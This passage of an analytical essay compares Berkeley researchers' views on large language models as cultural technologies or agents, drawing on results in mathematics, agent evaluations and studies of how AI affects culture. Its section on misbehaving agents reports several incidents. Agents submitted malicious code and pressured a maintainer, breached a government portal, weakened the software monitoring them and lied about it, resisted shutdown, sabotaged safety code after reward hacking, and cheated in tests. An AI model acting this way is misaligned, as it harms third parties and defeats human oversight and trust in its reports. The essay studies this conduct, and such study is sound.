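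These counts cover famous problems. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is more cautious about mathematics as a whole. METR judged in August that AI had probably sped up discovery, but found the value of the extra work hard to measure. In some areas the number of new papers had doubled in under a year, though progress may not have doubled with it.

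### Training on results

Training may explain how models reached their current abilities. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that systems trained to imitate people can become competent in many areas but are unlikely to go much beyond what people know. They expected the next advances to come from systems that learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

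Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that works in Lean. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced about 100 million more by attempting proofs and checking them in Lean.

A small calculation shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose people attack a certain kind of problem with method A 99 times in 100 and with method B once, and a model has learned to do the same. Method A works once in 1,000 attempts, while method B works half the time. Among the model's successful attempts, the share that used B is

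(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

If developers now train the model to repeat its own successes, it will use B about 83 per cent of the time, and almost always after another round of this training. More training to imitate people would have kept its use of B at 1 per cent.

Gopnik's side can also use the calculation in reply, because training could strengthen B only if the model tried it at least occasionally, and the model learned about B from people. Yue and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The models trained with rewards did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but when they had a great many attempts, the models without that training caught up and then solved more. The rewards had apparently made the models more reliable at finding solutions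 they could already reach.

But "could already reach" means less as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right. Each step is within the model's reach, but it will complete the whole proof only about once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice is never. If training raises the chance to 90 per cent per step, the model will complete the proof about 12 per cent of the time.

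Silver and Sutton agree with Gopnik about imitation. They point out that a system trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained the physical world in Newton's terms, but would have had to test its ideas against the world to go further. They disagree with her about how close we are to systems that can do this. A proof checker can test a mathematical argument instantly and at almost no cost, but a biologist may wait months for an experimental result, so success in mathematics does not show that the same method will work as quickly elsewhere.

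### What people contributed

Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and says he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead of him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts this repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's October results. Most of those results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Someone who credits Alpöge with the Riemann proof still has to explain the October results.

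Guidance can also be quite crude. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees asked Claude earlier in 2026 to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first failure, told it to "believe in yourself". Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It did not prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the request and says Claude offered to write it up as a paper. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide."

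The models also had a great deal of human mathematics to draw on. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. It also builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers spent years writing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used a technique from a paper he wrote with Sabine Braun. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned.

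Sauer's story supports both sides. The model passed on his technique, as Gopnik would expect. But someone had to see that it would work on two problems where he had not used it, and mathematicians, who also rely on earlier work, normally call that a discovery.

People also choose the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, often had to work out the most sensible version of a question that Erdős had left unclear, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that anyone can invent unsolved problems, such as finding a very remote digit of pi, but hardly any would teach us anything. He fears that AI is using up the good ones faster than people can replace them. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask.

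The best remaining defence of Gopnik's view is that people chose all of the famous problems before any model tried them. The zeta-function result is a partial exception, since nobody had asked for it.

Another reply is that mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as have it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Alpöge published no readable version of his proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of three companies' models. The guide reduces the proof to 13 statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things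 with them.

In this case, a model helped to discover something that people are struggling to pass on, whereas Gopnik describes models as good at passing on knowledge and poor at adding to it.

Models have also helped find errors. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Within about eight hours, several readers using AI models had reported problems in it. This is hard to reconcile with the *Science* article's claim that models have no conception of truth and falsity, unless "conception" means something that doesn't affect what a model can do.

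AI's record in mathematics is strong evidence against the claim that large models can only transmit what people already know. It is much weaker evidence about discovery in the physical world, where checking is slow. The record fits Jordan's idea that a large model pools many people's contributions, but it counts against his expectation that AI will speed mathematicians up without replacing them, because in October a model solved hundreds of problems with very little help.

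### Longer tasks

METR also measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on each task and then fits a curve to a model's results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

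The 27 hours are the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. The model fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. If *k* were 1, it would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of about three hours. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that are easy to check, so the figure may overstate the models' ability. Still, METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and models were also improving on tasks that are harder to score.

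A long software task involves many setbacks, such as a failed test or a missing file, and after each one the system has to find another way to the same result. The longer horizons therefore add to the evidence against Shalizi's view that large models have no goals. A system that can work around these setbacks meets Russell's standard for an agent, but not Farrell and colleagues' standard, because METR chose the tasks.

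### When agents misbehave

Finding another way to the same result is useful when that method is acceptable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with Claude Mythos 5, leaving internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

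The institute published a follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often. But when the institute asked it separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one of the agents then falsely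 denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said it was time to worry if agents broke out of containment. He is impatient with people who keep changing what would count as grounds for worry. His complaint is fair to some sceptics, but the incidents have at least three possible explanations. The system may have had a goal of its own. It may have pursued its assigned task too stubbornly, which OpenAI calls over-persistence. Or it may have played a character from its training text, such as the hacker or the rogue AI, as Shanahan's account of role play suggests.

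All three can produce the same bad act, so a single incident rarely reveals which one was the cause. Running the scenario again under different circumstances can reveal it.

| Change | The system has its own goal | It is over-persistent | It is playing a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it clear that stopping matters more than finishing | It still resists, perhaps secretly | It stops | It stops if the character would |
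| Take out anything that resembles a story about rogue AI | No change | No change | It misbehaves less |
| Give it unrelated tasks with the same opportunity | It seeks the same thing each time | It seeks whatever the task needs | Its conduct varies with the setting |

Researchers have made some of these changes. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, in up to 97 per cent of runs for one combination of model and instructions. How often they did so depended on how clearly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown and on whether the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

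Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran an early version of the experiment in 2025. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the models no longer resisted. This suggests the models had been too persistent in pursuing the task, or confused about which instruction mattered more. But in later experiments, some models resisted even clear instructions. The effect of mentioning survival suggests that role play also contributes.

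The Security Institute's replay is harder to interpret. A model that attacked because it believed everything was pretend should have stopped when told that the target was real. It may not have believed what it was told, or it may have attacked because that helped finish the task, which outweighed everything else. The contrast between its actions and its answers also fits role play, since the model may draw on people's discussions of ethics when asked about ethics and on quite different text in a hacking exercise. All the published results can be explained without assuming that the model had a goal from outside the test.

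An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the explanations can combine. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The model then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. In training runs where the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly disappeared. The likely explanation is that the model learned from people's writing to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that permission breaks this association.

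If that is right, the cultural view helps explain how a dangerous agent could arise. The reward led the model to cheat, and the model drew the rest of the character from human culture. Its sabotage of people's code would be harmful even if it were role play.

### How much the developer matters

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat on its task.

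| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All these developers pretrain their models on much the same human writing, so the writing can't account for most of the difference. Two Google models are near opposite ends of the table. How a company trains and tests a particular product evidently matters a great deal, as one would expect from Jordan's engineering view.

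The two models that ranked highest on general tests of ability cheated least. This counts against a simple version of the agentic-risk argument, in which more capable systems always behave worse. But even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would cheat on about 80 of them.

A model may also get good results because it recognises the test. In the Security Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one record of a test and one of real use, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people.

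Tests often contain odd names, convenient opportunities and tasks that nobody would really set. A model that has learned from human text will notice these, so recognising a test is not necessarily a bad sign, but it does make the cheating table hard to interpret. One remedy is to replay real tasks from customers who have agreed to it. Another is to compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it does not, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

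Together, these records strongly favour Russell over Farrell and colleagues on whether current systems steer towards results. They moderately support his claim that developers will sometimes give systems the wrong objectives, because the cheating models pursued something other than what their users wanted. They provide weaker support for the claim that capable systems will resist correction, since clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. People noticed the published incidents and responded to them, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about a system that nobody could stop.

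### Writing that becomes more alike

Gopnik and her co-authors would rather people paid attention to how large models affect culture. They worry, among other things, that a technology that summarises so much human writing will make new writing more uniform. Several experiments have now measured this.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with GPT-4's ideas as more creative on average, and the writers who were least creative to begin with gained the most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those written without its ideas.

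This resembles Jordan's traffic app, which gives every driver the same good advice. An editor who reads all the stories will notice that they are alike, though a reader who sees only one loses nothing.

Using several different models may not add much variety. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so a model that favours the comparison is passing on culture, but it passes on the most common part far more often than the rest.

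AI suggestions can also make writing more uniform by pulling it toward Western styles. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural topics, with or without suggestions from a model. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), they report that the suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans' and saved the Americans more time. This is what one would expect if a model is a summary that loses the most detail where it has the least data.

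Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become common, such as "delves". They estimated that people had used a large language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often also became more common in academic talks and podcasts after its release. Some of the speakers were probably reading from scripts that a model had helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from what they read.

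### A narrower range of research

James Evans, a co-author of the *Science* article, has looked for a similar effect in science with Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, was published in *Nature* in January 2026 and covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year sooner. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63 per cent with the use of AI, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent.

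Hao and colleagues argue that AI draws researchers towards established questions because it works best where there is already plenty of data. An ambitious young scientist would be sensible to choose those questions, even if science as a whole would benefit from someone working on others.

The study compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and the first group may already have been more ambitious or better funded. Most of the papers predate chatbots, and the AI in them was usually a specialised tool for analysing data. The study therefore shows a drawback of machine learning in science that may or may not apply to large models. The mathematical results of 2026 have not settled whether it does. A general model can attempt 4,000 problems from across a field, which might broaden research, but people had already decided that those problems were worth attempting.

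Large models can also reduce the supply of new human writing. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar question-and-answer sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, including Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to it.

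A programmer who gets a private answer from a model leaves no public answer for the next person with the same question, as if the villagers in Gopnik's story stopped bringing vegetables once the soup was ready. Developers can replace some of the lost writing by training models on code that a computer checks, but automatic checks can't detect that new software confuses its users.

### What authors receive

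The soup story also raises the question of payment. The largest sum so far comes from a lawsuit. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which means that American copyright law allows it without the authors' permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 books, or about

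$1,500 million / 500,000 = $3,000 per book,

before legal fees, with authors and publishers often sharing the money.

The settlement was compensation for how the company got the books. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys a printed book, scans it and trains a model on the scan owes the author only the price of a copy. The settlement therefore doesn't show what an author's contribution to a model is worth.

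Voluntary deals come closer. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year deal to license their books to an AI company for training. The deal paid $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. The price presumably reflects how much the developer wanted these books, and few people who have written something on the internet will receive such an offer.

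Paying everyone by volume would give very different amounts. Suppose a developer trains a model on 13 trillion tokens and shares $1 billion a year among all the writers in proportion to length. A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens, so its author would receive

130,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $10

a year. Someone who had written a hundred short answers on a programming site might get a dollar. A scheme based on how much each text improves the model would give more to rare and useful writing, but nobody can yet measure that reliably for a whole training set. The rule for sharing the money matters as much as the total, which is the kind of problem Jordan wants engineers to study, in the spirit of his model of a data market.

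The evidence on social effects moderately favours the cultural view. Its proponents expected large models to make culture more uniform and to leave most contributors unpaid, and both have happened to some extent. The measured effects on writing are consistent, while the narrowing of science is small and its cause is uncertain. More uniform writing is a good reason to take the social effects seriously, but it doesn't show what kind of thing a large model is, because the results would be much the same if large models were agents. A million people who took advice from one very persuasive person would also begin to write alike, and that person would also have learned from books without paying every author.

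## How these views and safety research coexist at Berkeley

Gopnik and Russell disagree about how much to fear dangerous AI agents, but both belong to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety centre. Its *Our People* page lists Russell, the roboticist Anca Dragan and the robot-learning researcher Pieter Abbeel among its faculty. Its affiliates include Gopnik, the computer-security researcher Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, who works on making machine-learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. Jordan and Recht appear in neither group.

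Affiliates need not share Russell's views. The affiliates include several philosophers, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and the sociologist Marion Fourcade, who has written with Henry Farrell about how algorithms classify people.

Even so, Jordan and Recht work close to the centre's members. Recht, Russell, Song and Dragan are professors of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and Jordan and Steinhardt have held joint posts in that department and statistics. Gopnik is in psychology, but she also belongs to the Berkeley AI Research Group, which Dragan helped to found. The safety centre's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also handles outreach for the group.

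Working in the same department makes cooperation easier, and these researchers have cooperated a good deal in their publications. Colleagues can cooperate for decades while one of them is badly mistaken, so sharing a department does not show who is right about AI.

### Papers across the divide

In 2002, Jordan and Russell published a paper with their students Eric Xing and Andrew Ng on sorting things into groups when only the user knows what makes two of them similar. One person might want to sort documents by topic and another by author. The user marks some pairs as similar, and the program learns a distance measure that puts those pairs close together. In his later work on alignment, Russell asks how a machine can learn what people want when they have not written it down, which is a much larger version of the same problem.

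Ng, who was Jordan's doctoral student, published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning with Russell in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse method searches for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a student at the safety centre, worked with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell on a cooperative version, in which the person knows the machine is learning from her and can teach it.

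Early solutions assumed that the person and the robot were perfectly rational and could agree on a plan in advance. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Jaime Fisac and colleagues, including Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths, replaced this assumption with findings from cognitive science. They designed their robot to treat the person's actions as imperfect and partly meant to instruct it, and the results suggest that this makes it a better collaborator. Griffiths therefore contributed both to Russell's programme for safe machines and to Gopnik's evidence about children, since he had also worked with her on the experiment in which four-year-olds accepted more readily than adults that a machine might need a combination of blocks.

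Jordan also helped develop reinforcement learning. In 2015 he, Abbeel, John Schulman and two others published trust region policy optimization, a method that limits how much each round of training can change a system's behaviour, so that one bad update does not ruin it. Schulman and others at OpenAI later simplified the method, and OpenAI used the simpler version to train ChatGPT on human ratings. Recht was sceptical of such methods and tested them. In 2018 he, Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy showed that a simple random search could compete with them at teaching simulated robots to walk. The dispute was about performance on a shared set of tasks, so an experiment could do much to settle it.

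Jordan's work with Steinhardt brings economics and safety closer together. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023), Meena Jagadeesan, Jordan, Steinhardt and Nika Haghtalab, another of the centre's affiliates, showed that better models can leave users worse off. Suppose three companies give advice, 60 per cent of users need answer A and 40 per cent need answer B, and the companies cannot tell the users apart. Each user chooses a company that gives the answer they need, or chooses at random if none does.

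If all three companies answer A, each gets a third of the users. A company that switched to B would get the 40 per cent who need B, so one of them switches, and every user can then find the right answer. Better data might let the companies divide users into groups in which only 10 per cent need the less common answer. A company that served this minority would get 10 per cent of the group instead of a third, so none would. Each company would then be wrong about only 10 per cent of users, but those users could not get the right answer from any company. An evaluator who tested the models one at a time would see only the improvement in accuracy.

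Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt followed this in 2024 with *Safety vs. Performance*. In their model, an unsafe product damages a well-known company's reputation, while a newcomer attracts less scrutiny. The newcomer can therefore concentrate on performance and needs much less data to catch up. Jordan has reason to welcome the extra competition, but the newcomer may be competing by taking less care, as safety researchers fear companies will do in a race.

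### Curiosity and control

Gopnik has long worked with computer scientists. She led a $2.5 million multidisciplinary project on causal learning, and her blicket studies have since become tests for AI systems. A more recent project also bears on Russell's argument. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares adults, children and AI agents in a computer game about gathering materials and making tools. Aly Lidayan, a doctoral student at the safety centre, worked on it with Abbeel, Gopnik and others.

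They wanted to know what drives exploration when nobody has set a goal. One candidate was empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next:

empowerment = max I(action; result)

Here I is the information, in bits, that the choice of action gives about the result, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action. The user of a machine with four buttons has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment if each button reliably does something different, and none if they all do the same thing. People who explored more successfully tended to have more empowerment and to reach a wider variety of situations. A measure of how much they learned about the game's workings did not predict success as consistently.

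Lidayan and colleagues suggest that designers could use such measures to reward artificial agents for exploring, which would bring machines closer to the active learning that Gopnik admires in children. But Russell fears that capable systems will seek control because it helps them reach other goals, and a reward for empowerment would make control a goal in itself. This is harmless in a small game, but anyone who gave the same reward to an agent with access to real computers would need to limit what it could control.

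Michael Cohen, a research fellow at the centre under Russell's supervision, also defends the view that imitation is fairly safe. He and Marcus Hutter argued that systems trained only to imitate people would probably not cause extinction. In other research, he identifies conditions under which agents that plan far ahead could be expected to escape human control. Cohen and Gopnik both distinguish sharply between imitating people and pursuing goals, but Gopnik stresses how hard it is to build a real agent, while Cohen examines what would happen if someone built one.

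### Who signed the public statements

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023 says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation, did his doctorate at Berkeley, partly at Russell's centre. Russell, Song, Dragan and Steinhardt all signed, as did the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian. Gopnik, Jordan and Recht are not among the hundreds of signatories shown on the statement's page.

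Their absence is weak evidence of what they think. People decline to sign things because nobody asked them, because they dislike petitions or because they object to one comparison. Suppose 30 per cent of the professors who agreed with the statement signed it, and nobody who disagreed did. If a professor seemed equally likely to agree or disagree beforehand, the chance that she agreed would still be

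0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 41 per cent

after she failed to sign. What Gopnik, Jordan and Recht have written about AI is much better evidence.

The signatures on the statement show that a person can know how readily people see minds in things, or prefer technology that helps groups cooperate, and still regard extinction as a serious risk. Juliana Schroeder, a professor at Berkeley's business school who studies how people judge what others think and feel, signed it. So did Audrey Tang, who as Taiwan's digital minister promoted the kind of software that *How AI Fails Us* praised for helping citizens find agreement.

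In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released a statement that went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Russell was one of the leading signatories of the statement, which has since collected more than 134,000 signatures. In a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, he wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is generous, because the statement uses the word "prohibition", though it also sets conditions for ending it.

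The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is closer to Jordan's concerns. It warns against replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. *How AI Fails Us* criticised both in 2021. Dragan, also a vice-president for AI safety at Google, signed another statement in 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. It was for employees of leading AI companies, so most professors could not have signed it.

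### What each side asks for

The two groups' practical demands overlap more than their arguments do. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Russell, Song, Dragan and Abbeel wrote with others, sets out demands from safety researchers. *Science* published it in 2024, ten months before Gopnik's article in the same journal.

| Measure | Gopnik, Jordan and Recht | Russell and other safety researchers |
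|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Jordan wants reliable evidence about what systems do, and contracts that discourage bluffing | Independent auditors, and proof of safety before release |
| Liability | Gopnik wants it for misinformation | Developers should answer for harms they could have foreseen and prevented |
| New institutions | Gopnik compares AI with print and electricity, which needed editors and safety codes | Regulators with the expertise and power to stop unsafe systems |
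| Payment for data | Gopnik and Jordan both want it | The 2023 and 2025 statements do not mention it |
| Limits on development | Jordan wants different products and better markets | Russell supports a conditional prohibition on superintelligence |

Outside checks are the easiest point of agreement, because an auditor can count how often a model breaks the rules without deciding whether it has a mind. Recht thinks statistical testing has done a great deal of good in regulating medicines, and Russell uses the regulation of medicines as one of his models for regulating AI. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. Its auditors could use prediction-powered inference to correct an automated judge.

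The agreement on liability does not go as far, because liability works much better for some harms than for others. Suppose a company has $50 billion and is considering a product with a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage through false statements. It can expect to pay $100,000, which is the full average cost of the harm. Now suppose that another product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The average harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to lose only

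0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

Liability would therefore make the company take misinformation seriously but would hardly affect a decision that risked catastrophe. Someone who worries mainly about harms like misinformation can be content with lawsuits, but Russell has good reason to want safety checks before release.

The demand for payment for data comes mostly from Gopnik and Jordan. In a keynote in Paris in February 2025, which the business school HEC Paris wrote up in *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, Jordan accused technology leaders of wanting to "take, for free, all the knowledge produced by humanity". He told Machine Learning Street Talk that developers return no value to the people whose data they use. Paying those people would be fairer, but it would not make an agent easier to control, and a superintelligence could be safe even if the writers it learned from received nothing.

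Jordan and Russell both object to the race between AI companies. In Paris, Jordan said the race to build the biggest language model "is going to ruin us", and wanted economists to help design markets and regulation that would increase social welfare. Russell thinks the race could end in extinction and wants governments to stop its most dangerous part. They could support the same rules on disclosure and competition. They would disagree about a cap on the capabilities of new models, since the case for a cap depends on the danger that Jordan doubts.

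### Students, money and attention

The two approaches compete for doctoral students. Jordan fears that talk of superintelligence makes young researchers feel there is nothing left for them to do. Former members of Russell's centre, however, have found plenty to work on. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and Fisac at Princeton, while others went to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The centre's interns included Beth Barnes, who was in the first group and went on to found METR, and Neel Nanda, who later reran the shutdown experiments at Google DeepMind. But these people chose to work on safety, so their careers are weak evidence about students who heard the same warnings and gave up on the field.

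Students can also combine the two approaches. Haghtalab and Russell jointly supervise Mark Bedaywi, who works on both AI safety and the economics of computation. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, another affiliate of the centre, has designed a course on what happens when statistical inference and algorithms replace human judgment in decisions about society, which is very close to the subject of Recht's book.

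Competition for money is harder to see. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, gave about $5.5 million to start Russell's centre in 2016, whereas the McDonnell Foundation gave $2.5 million to Gopnik's project on causal learning. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might never have funded research on children, so a grant to one side does not necessarily take money from the other. Attention is probably scarcer than money. When Russell warned in February 2026 that large technology companies were gambling with the future of humanity, Fortune reported it. A proposal for a better data market is unlikely to attract as many readers.

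### Few direct exchanges

Russell has rarely exchanged views in print with Gopnik, Jordan or Recht, although they have many colleagues and students in common. The *Harvard Data Science Review* printed eleven comments on Jordan's essay about AI, none of them by Russell. Russell, Dragan, Griffiths and Gopnik all contributed to *Possible Minds*, John Brockman's 2019 collection of essays about AI, but their essays were not replies to one another. Recht has criticised Russell's view of intelligence in print, apparently without a reply from Russell.

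In the week before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Jordan gave his keynote at a conference held at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February. On the same two days, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, held its first conference at the OECD headquarters in Paris.
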